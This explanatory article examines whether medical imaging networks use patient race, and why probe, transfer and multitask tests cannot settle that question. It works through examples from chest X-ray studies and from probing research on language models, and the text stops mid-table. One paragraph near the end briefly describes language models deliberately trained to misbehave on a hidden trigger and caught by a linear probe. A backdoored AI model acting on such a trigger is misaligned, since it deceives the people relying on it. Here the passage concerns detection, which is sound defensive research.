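# Finding out which information a neural network uses: what transfer, multitask and representation tests can and cannot show

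## What does it mean for a neural network to use a piece of information?

Neural networks trained only to detect disease in medical images, such as chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, often also encode other information about the patient, including race, sex and age. A network can encode this information without using it to predict disease. Whether the network uses it matters for fairness, because a diagnosis that changes with a patient's race may harm some patients, and for reliability, because a rule that depends on who the patient is may fail in a hospital with different patients. This is hard to determine because the numbers inside a network are unlabeled, and the most obvious test, checking whether another classifier can predict the attribute from those numbers, shows only whether the information is present.

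### A chest X-ray classifier and its data

Take a network that receives a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of 14 labels, among them pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding". Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide such a network into two parts. The backbone, meaning all layers before the last, turns the image into a list of numbers. These numbers are the features, or the representation. The network they studied, a standard design called DenseNet-121, produces 1,024 of them in its penultimate layer. The last layer is the prediction layer. For each label it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

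z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b, and probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights in both parts until the outputs fit the labels. All 14 outputs share the same features but have their own weights, so a feature that matters for detecting a fracture may have almost no effect on the effusion score. No feature has a name such as "heart size" or "age".

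The usual measure of such a classifier is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three patients with effusion score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. AUC measures only ranking, so a classifier with a good AUC can still make many errors if the threshold for turning scores into yes or no is badly chosen. The network that Glocker and colleagues trained reached an AUC for effusion of 0.87 on one dataset and 0.90 on another.

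Those two datasets recur throughout this literature. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. A rule-based program extracted the 14 labels from the radiologists' reports and marked each as positive, negative or uncertain. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) added the reports themselves and more information about the patients. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) contains 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016.

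Neither collection is racially balanced. In the samples that Glocker and colleagues drew, White patients account for 78% of the CheXpert scans and 77% of the MIMIC-CXR scans, Black patients for 7% and 19%, and Asian patients for 15% and 4%. Black patients are also younger on average, by five to eight years in CheXpert. Label frequencies differ too. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of scans from White patients show pleural effusion, compared with 16% of scans from Black patients.

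### Networks that recognise race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, though radiologists have generally assumed that race is almost impossible to tell from such images. On chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and about 0.96 when trained on one collection and tested on the other. The AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 per examination on chest CT and was 0.81 on mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct, distinct from genetic ancestry. They limited the study to Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently.

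They then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age with 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. When they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the X-ray networks still reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Blacking out any one cell of a three-by-three grid had little effect. Networks still recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Training on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of disease did have a large effect, lowering the AUC to 0.75.

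In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption about radiologists. Three specialists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, judged the race of patients in 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by sex, age and race. They did slightly better than guessing. On the same images, a simple classifier using the features of a foundation model (a large pretrained network whose features serve many later tasks) reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the classifier had trained on examples with known race and the radiologists had no practice.

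Researchers still disagree about what carries the signal. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate it, and they doubted that local differences in how hospitals take images explain it, because the networks worked across hospitals. Later work gives such differences more weight. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute heavily, and that even a count of an image's grey levels is enough to predict race. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, also attributes race recognition largely to non-biological factors. For ultrasound videos of the heart, the experiments in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* suggest that networks predict race from its known correlates,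 and the predictions transferred poorly between institutions. If the patient's position is part of the signal, a network might respond to race only through position, and the phrase "uses race" does not make that clear.

This ability caused alarm because a disease classifier could use it in a shortcut, a prediction rule that relies on an association in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. In MIMIC-CXR, the odds of an effusion label are about 0.37 for a scan from a White patient and 0.19 for a scan from a Black patient. A network that recognised race could therefore reduce its training error by roughly halving the odds of effusion for Black patients. An X-ray given a 50% probability of effusion for a White patient would then get about 34% for a Black patient. In a hospital where effusion is equally common in both groups, this adjustment would cause the network to miss disease in Black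 patients, and a radiologist who cannot see race in the image would have little chance of noticing why.

Gichoya and colleagues combined their finding that networks can recognize race in medical images with other researchers' reports that chest X-ray networks make different errors for different racial groups. They wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), drew a similar conclusion from the fact that race could be read from the features of a network trained only to detect disease. Neither version altered the racial information in a disease classifier to see whether its diagnoses changed.

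### Four separate claims

Several claims separate "a network can recognise race in X-rays" from "this network harms Black patients because it recognises race", and each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the image contains information about race, that a particular network encodes this information in its features, that the network uses it for the prediction, and that this use causes a subgroup gap, which is a difference in accuracy or error rates between groups of people.

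Researchers can show that an image contains information about an attribute by training a network to detect it. Gichoya and colleagues did this for race in X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.98. A network trained to detect effusion may have discarded much of what the image contained, so their result doesn't show whether such a network retains information about race.

A network encodes an attribute if some classifier can predict it from the network's features better than chance. A small classifier trained on fixed features is called a probe. Probes usually predict an attribute less well than a network trained for that purpose. In the mammogram study *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network trained to predict race reached an AUC of 0.95, while classifiers built on the backbones of breast-density networks reached 0.79 to 0.83. Results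 vary considerably even for one kind of image. Using DenseNet-121 disease networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, Banerjee and colleagues predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, while Sutariya and Petersen reached only 0.64. Sutariya and Petersen had trained their network on one frontal image per patient and randomly varied the images during training. Earlier studies had linked these precautions to less bias. Results also depend on the attribute. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78 for race and 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, using features from three pretrained image networks on CheXpert.

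Probe scores can mislead. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh, 2024), a probe trained on CT features ranked Black patients with an AUC of 0.86 but classified only 18% of them correctly, because about 94% of the patients were White and the probe defaulted to predicting that group. A low score can also mislead. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes features from which linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the features, recovered almost nothing about patients' demographics, while more flexible probes recovered a great deal. A finding that information is "not encoded" therefore always means only that the classifiers tried could not read it.

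A network uses a piece of information if changing that information, with all else held fixed, would change the network's output. Reading the information from unchanged features does not test this. Sutariya and Petersen distinguish between what models can do and what they do. Recent measurements suggest that the gap between the two is wide. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), how strongly medical foundation models encoded age did not predict how much they relied on it. Holding all else fixed can be difficult. Age changes the heart and lungs that the network is supposed to examine, so it may not be possible to alter a patient's apparent age without affecting any sign of disease.

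Finally, a subgroup gap is a difference in error rates between groups, which doesn't establish whether the network uses group membership. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as such a difference in performance, without specifying its cause. A network that ignores race could still err more often in one group, for instance because the disease is harder to see in that group or the labels are worse. It is also possible for a network to use race and err equally often in every group.

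### Three relations between two tasks

The distinction between encoded and used is easiest to see in a case small enough to calculate. Glocker and colleagues imagine points on a plane, each with two features, x₁ and x₂. One task is to tell a point's colour, blue or orange. The other is to tell its shape, circle or cross. Colour stands for the disease and shape for the patient's race. They distinguish three ways in which the tasks can relate:

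- A: the tasks depend on separate features.
- B: the tasks depend on the same features but weight them differently.
- C: the answers themselves are correlated, so that solving one task partly solves the other.

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A positive score means blue in the colour task and circle in the shape task. The following rules give one example of each relation.

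| Relation | Colour score | Shape score | AUC for shape, from the features that decide colour | How often colour gives the right shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | x₂ | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1.0 | 50% |
| C | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + ½x₂ | 1.0 | 90% |

In case B, the point (2, 1) has a colour score of 3 and a shape score of 1, so it is a blue circle. The point (1, 2) has scores of 3 and −1, so it is a blue cross. The point (−1, −2) is an orange circle, and (−2, −1) is an orange cross. Surprisingly, all four combinations are equally common, because the colour score x₁ + x₂ and the shape score x₁ − x₂ are independent. The two scores are jointly normal, and their covariance is the variance of x₁ minus the variance of x₂, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

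Suppose a network has learned to classify colour by giving both features a weight of 1. A new prediction layer on the same features, with weights 1 and −1, classifies shape without error, so the features fully encode shape. Yet exactly half of the blue points are circles, and the colour score predicts shape with an AUC of 0.5. The colour network does not use shape either, because swapping a point's two features reverses its shape without changing its colour score. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) have opposite shapes, but both have a colour score of 3.

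Looking at one feature at a time would be misleading. The sign of x₁ alone matches a point's colour 75% of the time and its shape 75% of the time. A search of the network for features that matter to colour and also correlate with shape would find both features, even though colour and shape are unrelated. The tasks differ in how the prediction layer combines the features.

In case B the two weight vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. Perpendicular weights imply independent tasks here only because the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In general, let u and v be the weight vectors of the two tasks and S the covariance matrix of the features, the table of their variances and covariances. The covariance of the two scores is then u′Sv, where u′ is u written as a row. For jointly normal features, the tasks are independent exactly when u′Sv = 0.

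If x₁ has a variance of 4 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same, the weight vectors are still perpendicular, but u′Sv is now 4 − 1 = 3, the scores have a correlation of 0.6, and about 70% of blue points are circles. Shape would need weights of (1, −4) to be independent of colour again, and these are not perpendicular to (1, 1). The angle between weight vectors therefore reveals little about how the scores are related unless we also know the variances and covariances of the features. Features in real networks are seldom normally distributed, and without normality u′Sv = 0 rules out only a linear association between the scores.

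Glocker and colleagues conclude that when race should play no part in a diagnosis, a model in case C should be avoided, while a model in case B is potentially safe even though its features reveal race. A probe cannot distinguish these cases, because its AUC would be 1.0 in both. Their conclusion about B is right, but their conclusion about C is stricter than the definition of use requires. Effusion is less common among the Black patients in both datasets, so even a perfect detector that responded only to fluid around the lungs would give outputs correlated with race. Such a correlation can result from a shortcut or from correct diagnoses of a disease that is more common in one group than in another.

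## If race can be read from a disease model's features, does the model use it?

If a new classifier can predict race from a disease model's features, that does not by itself show that the model has learned to recognise race or takes it into account. This test is a common basis for arguing that disease models use race. It relies on transfer learning, in which researchers reuse part of a network trained for one task in another. Glocker and colleagues ran the same procedure on networks that had no opportunity to learn racial differences, and most of the results were almost the same.

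### The transfer test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the primary task, in this case detecting disease in chest X-rays.
2. Freeze the backbone, so that its weights can no longer change, and remove the disease prediction layer.
3. Attach a new prediction layer and train it to predict race from the frozen features, using patients whose race is known.
4. Measure how well the new layer predicts race in other patients.

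Glocker and colleagues call this the supervised prediction layer information test, or SPLIT. Training on the race labels changes only the new layer, which has 3,072 weights and three constants when there are three racial groups and 1,024 features. The millions of weights in the backbone stay as they were after disease training. Because the new layer is so simple, a high score suggests that the backbone already did most of the processing needed to distinguish the racial groups.

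Gichoya and colleagues applied a test of this kind to disease detection models. They could predict race from the features even where race and disease were poorly correlated, and they concluded that such models risk unintentionally using race in their decisions. This conclusion depends on two unsafe inferences, first from the new layer's score to what the backbone has learned, and then from what the backbone has learned to how the disease model makes its predictions.

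This test can't show whether the model uses race in its predictions, because step 2 discards the original prediction layer, which determines how each feature affects the diagnosis. The AUC for race would be the same whether that layer gave a race-related feature a large weight or a weight of 0.

Predicting race from a disease model's features doesn't show that the backbone learned to represent race during training. The features may allow the prediction simply because they preserve much of the image, whatever the network was trained to do. Finding out requires running the same test on backbones with different training.

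### Four backbones

Glocker and colleagues used 76,205 CheXpert scans for training and 38,240 for testing, with no patient in both sets. Their main backbone came from a disease network trained on all patients. They trained a second on only the 59,238 scans from White patients, so race did not vary during disease training. A third came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The fourth was untrained, with random weights. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two.

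| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Training on X-rays from all three groups improved the AUC by at most 0.01 over training on everyday photographs. The results for sex followed the same pattern. For that test, Glocker and colleagues replaced the backbone trained on White patients with one trained only on men. The AUC for sex exceeded 0.90 whether the backbone was trained on men, all patients or photographs, and random weights also gave a clearly positive result. The findings were similar with MIMIC-CXR and with a different network design, ResNet-34.

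Random weights can work because they preserve some properties of the image. An untrained backbone mixes pixel values without regard to their meaning, but different images still produce different mixtures. Glocker and colleagues liken the combination of a random backbone and a trained prediction layer to a shallow model with limited capacity, similar to logistic regression. Such a model does not need a detailed representation of anatomy to do better than chance, given the evidence that race can be predicted from counts of grey levels alone.

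These baselines undo the inference because the test is positive even where the conclusion would be false. A network trained on photographs of dogs and cars has no diagnosis for race to influence. Glocker and colleagues liken the test to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of race-using models for which the test is positive, and specificity is the share of other models for which it is negative. A positive result multiplies the odds that a model uses race by

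sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

With a specificity of 90%, this factor would be 10, and someone who had put the probability at 30% should raise it to about 81%. The factor falls to 1 if the specificity is 0, which leaves the probability at 30%. All three baselines tested positive, which gives no reason to think that the specificity is high, though the sample is small and two of the three are not disease models.

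The backbone trained only on White patients is the most informative comparison, because it belongs to a real disease model. That model had no Black patients to learn from, so it cannot have learned to lower its estimates for them. It could still respond to something that differs between racial groups, such as image brightness, if that also varies among White patients and helps to detect disease. The comparison therefore rules out a racial shortcut learned from the training data, but not every way an image's racial information might affect the output.

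The baselines also do not show that the model trained on all patients ignores race, because a model could rely on information that any reasonable backbone would preserve. If its AUC had been far above that of the photograph backbone, this would have shown that training on X-rays made race easier to read, but not whether the model uses race.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, develops the general point that a probe's score has no fixed meaning. Garg proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The useful quantity is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

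(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg measures all three terms as the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains, but the same arithmetic with AUCs gives a rough estimate for X-rays. For Black patients in CheXpert, the disease backbone reaches an AUC of 0.78, random weights reach 0.67, and a network trained directly to predict race reaches 0.98. The disease backbone therefore gains 0.11 over random weights, out of a possible 0.31, or about 35%. This share depends heavily on the baseline, and it falls to zero if the baseline is the photograph backbone instead of random weights.

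A probe's score also depends on the ceiling, which is set by how much information the data contain. In one of Garg's experiments, small networks had to combine the results of several simulated studies, and a probe's score for an intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The score fell because the new data contained less information about that quantity, not because the network's features had deteriorated. The probe recovered 82% of what was available above the floor, compared with 78% before. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the demographics of their users. Some claims held up against a floor computed from the input text, but the text itself largely explained others. Garg presents the method as a way to judge how meaningful a score is before intervening in the network, not as a test of whether the network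 uses the information.

### Can a model use information that no probe can read?

Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive transfer result is necessary but not sufficient to establish that a model uses an attribute. If so, a negative result would show that the model does not use it. That inference holds for the cases that probably worry people most, but not in general if "use" means that changing the attribute alone would change the output.

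Let a be the attribute and b another property of the image. They are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The backbone produces a single feature, a × b, and the model predicts disease whenever this feature is positive.

| a | b | Feature a × b | Output | Output after flipping a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | disease | no disease |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | no disease | disease |
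| −1 | +1 | −1 | no disease | disease |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | disease | no disease |

Flipping a reverses the diagnosis in every row, yet a cannot be predicted from the feature alone. Among images with a feature of +1, half have a = +1 and half have a = −1, and the same is true of images with a feature of −1. Any probe for a therefore has an AUC of 0.5. The backbone needed a to compute the feature, but a cannot be recovered from the feature without knowing b.

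The attribute is completely hidden only if b is +1 in exactly half of the images. If b were +1 in 60% of images, a probe could read a with an AUC of 0.6. In a network with 1,024 features, it would be surprising if the attribute were this well hidden in every feature, so the example refutes the claim in principle but doesn't suggest that the problem is common.

A more natural example is a network that corrects for an attribute. Radiologists often judge whether a heart is enlarged by dividing its width by the width of the chest, with 0.5 as the usual limit. Suppose a network computes only this ratio, and that the ratio in healthy people has the same average, 0.45, and the same spread whatever their size. The ratio then carries no information about how wide a healthy person's chest is, so a probe on this one feature would not find chest width. But the network does use chest width. If someone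 edited an X-ray to narrow a 30-centimetre chest to 25 centimetres and left the 13.5-centimetre heart alone, the ratio would rise from 0.45 to 0.54 and the network would report an enlarged heart.

Whether these examples count against Glocker and colleagues depends on the definition of use. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, separate three properties that researchers often conflate. Features encode an attribute if they have any statistical dependence on it, measured as mutual information. A family of probes can decode the attribute if at least one probe in the family predicts it with an error below a chosen limit. A classifier uses the attribute if intervening to change the attribute's value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

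They prove that features can encode an attribute without making it decodable. Suppose an attribute M follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only feature is M², which gives the size of M but not its sign. The guess for M with the lowest average squared error is then always 0, the same as without the feature. They also prove that an attribute can be decodable without the classifier using it, as the example of colours and shapes showed. They leave open whether a classifier can use an attribute that its features do not encode.

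The chest example shows that it can. Narrowing everyone's chest while leaving their hearts unchanged would increase the number of positive results, so the network uses chest width by Su and Zhang's definition too. In the product example, by contrast, setting a to +1 for everyone diagnoses half of the patients with disease, and so does setting it to −1. The overall distribution of outputs stays the same even though every individual's diagnosis depends on a. An auditor who looks only at overall rates would therefore find no effect, while one who cares about individual patients would say that the model uses a.

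The claim does hold if "used" means that the outputs differ statistically between groups. The prediction layer computes its output only from the features, and a probe could copy that layer. So if the output helps to guess a patient's race, the features must help at least as much. A sufficiently flexible probe will therefore always give a positive result in the third relation that Glocker and colleagues describe, where the answers to the two tasks are correlated.

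Their own test uses a linear layer, which can miss group information that affects the score. Take the same a and b as before, but let the model's score be b × (1 + a/2). The score is 1.5 or −1.5 when a = +1, and 0.5 or −0.5 when a = −1. For images with b = +1, the predicted probability of disease is then 82% when a = +1 and 62% when a = −1. For images with b = −1, it is 18% and 38%. The model is therefore more confident about the group with a = +1. A linear probe on this score has an AUC of 0.5, because neither group has systematically higher scores, but a probe that uses the score's absolute value can read a without error.

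A negative result can also come from a weak experiment. Su and Zhang tested whether networks that classify the intent of drones in short videos encode the speed at which a drone approaches or recedes. The best positive correlation between a probe's predictions and the true speed was 0.08. But the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so it could not show whether the information was missing or the sample was too small. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) even reports places in networks that count objects in images where edits change the answer although probes recover little about the count.

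For race in chest X-rays, the weakness of negative results has mattered little in practice so far, because the transfer test was positive for every backbone that Glocker and colleagues tried. It matters more when developers want to present a failed probe as proof that their model ignores race.

### Would a better probe help?

Language model researchers faced the same difficulty several years before the dispute about X-rays. They trained probes to read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the features of networks trained on text. The probes were often very accurate, but it was unclear whether this was due to the network or to the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task if the features preserve the input.

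Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task. In the real task, a probe assigned one of 45 grammatical tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammatical knowledge does not help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

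On features from ELMo, a language network released in 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which used random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score on the real task was poor evidence that ELMo represented grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular method for restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

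Selectivity could also reverse a conclusion about which of the network's layers was better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe may have been slightly more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

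Control tasks led to a dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Supporters of simple probes wanted to find easily accessible information, and some researchers assumed that a linear probe was more likely to find features that the network uses. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. According to Belinkov's summary in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they argued that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the features contain. They also objected that control tasks are unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

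A probe can also be too powerful. Features cannot contain more information about race than the X-ray from which the network computed them. If a backbone preserves the whole image in scrambled form, an ideal probe would undo the scrambling and predict race as well as a network trained directly on the image. Its accuracy would then measure how much information about race the X-ray contains, and would reveal little about what disease training had done.

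A compromise is to measure how hard the information is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the features. Labels that a probe must memorise need more bits than labels that follow a simple rule. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites one of their comparisons, in which accuracy was fairly close, at 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the real task needed only 85 kilobits and the control task needed 470. Ease of extraction may be related to use. Belinkov mentions a study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties that were easier to extract by this measure were also more likely to guide the model's predictions. Such a correlation can suggest which properties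 to examine first, but it cannot settle whether a particular model uses a particular property.

All of these measures rest on assumptions. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. These results cast doubt on the assumption that success with random labels must be due to the probe alone. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that the accuracy of a single type of probe could vary by up to about 8% between training runs. Instead of training a probe, they proposed grouping the features of examples with the same label into regions that do not overlap. For 17 grammatical tags, most of the language networks they studied needed only 17 regions, which means linear boundaries can separate the tags. One network, RoBERTa-large,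 needed 1,487, so a linear probe might underestimate what its features contain.

Memorisation is not a serious worry in the X-ray experiments, because the new prediction layer was linear and Glocker and colleagues tested it on patients who were not in the training data. If they had assigned each patient a random race, the layer could not have predicted the assignments of new patients. Control tasks are also hard to apply here because they depend on the same word recurring in many sentences, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them even to whole sentences. Even a perfect probe would only show whether the features encode race. The AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for the photograph backbone are therefore evidence that its features encode race, but not evidence about any diagnosis.

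### Information that the task never needed

Another kind of control changes the network's training instead of the probe's. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then probed the features for the tense of the main verb and for whether its subject and object were singular or plural. To test whether the networks encoded tense because they needed it, they built a control dataset of 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because the tense never changed, it could not help a network tell right answers from wrong ones. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

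The probes read tense about equally well whether the network had been trained on mixed tenses or on the past tense alone. For one network design, accuracy was 82.9% and 82.8% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. For subject number, the figures were 79.5% and 78.8%. The words that carried the probed property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising individual words could not explain the result.

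Glocker and colleagues trained one backbone only on White patients, so its training set was in effect a control dataset for race. In both studies, the researchers held an attribute constant during training so that learning it could not help with the task, yet a probe could read the attribute about as well as when it varied. Neither study needed to settle what counts as a good probe, because the same probe produced similar results whether or not the attribute could have helped.

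Ravichander and colleagues traced much of the information about tense to an earlier stage of training. Their networks started from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing words that another system had learned from a large body of text. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense in the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The same could happen in medical imaging, where disease networks often start with weights from ImageNet. A probe on the finished network measures the combined effect of both stages, so training on the disease task may have contributed little to a high score.

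Pretraining was not the whole explanation, because probes still read tense with about 63% accuracy from networks trained only on the past tense with random embeddings. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built a fully controlled artificial task. The inputs were pairs of strings of a's and b's, and the correct answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings, at a random position after the first letter, so its presence was pure noise. Probes of networks trained on this task could still detect whether a string contained a c well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded this less well, which suggests that limited capacity makes a network discard more of the information irrelevant to its task. A more powerful probe did not necessarily detect the c any better.

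These networks were small by current standards, but recent models show the same tendency. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed a picture to three models that process both images and text, and asked them to say in one word whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the models' internal features predicted almost every property of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and the number of background objects not mentioned in the question. The final scores for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Probes that also used the scores of other possible words recovered more of the irrelevant information.

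This finding complicates the use of outputs as evidence too. An attribute can leave a statistical trace in a model's full list of scores without noticeably affecting the answer the user receives. Similarly, the combined scores of a disease model with 14 outputs could reveal race even if the score for effusion were the same in both groups. An audit therefore has to specify which output it is about.

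### How researchers judge probing in 2026

The arguments about control tasks and probe complexity are mostly over, and researchers now routinely distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for understanding neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing alone generally provides no actionable understanding of a network's mechanisms. They consider probes suitable for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and auditing models for sensitive information. They consider it a mistake to infer from a probe that a model uses a property, or from a low score that the property is absent.

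They recommend that researchers report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, examine all layers instead of only the best one, and check that results are stable across training runs. They also ask researchers to test causation by removing or replacing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers would then use probing mainly to generate hypotheses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) takes the same position and compares the problem to one in neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

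A probe can be enough when the goal is detection. Barez and colleagues describe work on language models that researchers had trained to behave badly whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A simple linear probe distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUC above 0.99. A warning system can rely on such a probe even if the model does not use the exact signal the probe detects, as long as the two reliably occur together. Similarly, if a hospital shares the features of its X-rays, the ability to read race from them is a privacy concern regardless of how the disease model makes its predictions. An audit of whether race influences diagnoses needs further evidence, because a high probe score does not show that the model uses race.

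Even a causal test has to target the right part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output is the second hidden value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, but changing that value from 5 to 0 leaves the output at 9. The output still depends on i + j through the second hidden value, so raising i from 2 to 3 raises the output to 10. Testing only the first hidden value could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the network does not use i + j.

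## Does training on several tasks at once reveal what a model relies on?

A multitask model has one backbone and a separate prediction layer for each task, and all of the tasks help to shape the backbone's features. Unlike a transfer test, which leaves the backbone unchanged, multitask training lets researchers vary how strongly the backbone encodes an attribute and observe the effects.

Researchers have used such models in two ways. Glocker and colleagues added race and sex as extra tasks and checked whether disease detection improved. This comparison gives weak evidence about whether a model uses that information. Another group trained 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees and checked whether stronger encoding went with less fair predictions. This evidence is stronger, but it applies to a way of training networks rather than to any one network.

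### Adding race and sex as extra tasks

Glocker and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 jointly on disease, sex and race, using the same scans they had used to train their disease-only network. The joint network recognised race and sex about as well as networks trained for those tasks alone. Its AUC for effusion was 0.86 on CheXpert and 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the disease-only network. Its AUC for "no finding" was 0.86 and 0.85, compared with 0.87 and 0.85. They write that this may suggest race and sex are not informative for detecting disease in this setting.

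The premise is that if race helped to predict disease, a network given race labels during training should detect disease better. The joint network did not, so by this argument race does not help, and a disease network would have no reason to use it.

However, AUC barely changes when a network uses race as a shortcut. Suppose a network that ignores race has an AUC of 0.90 in every group, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for patients with and without effusion. Suppose also that, as in MIMIC-CXR, 19% of scans come from Black patients, and 16% of those scans show effusion, compared with 27% of scans from everyone else. If the network corrects every score perfectly for race, roughly halving the predicted odds of effusion for Black patients, its overall AUC rises only from 0.900 to 0.902. The AUC within each group stays the same because the correction doesn't change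 the order of that group's scores.

The correction would still matter to patients. At a threshold where the original network detected 83% of effusions and gave 20% of healthy patients a false alarm, the corrected network would detect only 73% of effusions in Black patients and give 11% of healthy Black patients a false alarm. Comparing AUCs to two decimal places could easily fail to show this change.

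Error rates are more informative, and Glocker and colleagues report them too. They set one threshold for each network, chosen to give 20% false alarms across all patients. These are the results for effusion on MIMIC-CXR:

| Network | Patients | AUC | Effusions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
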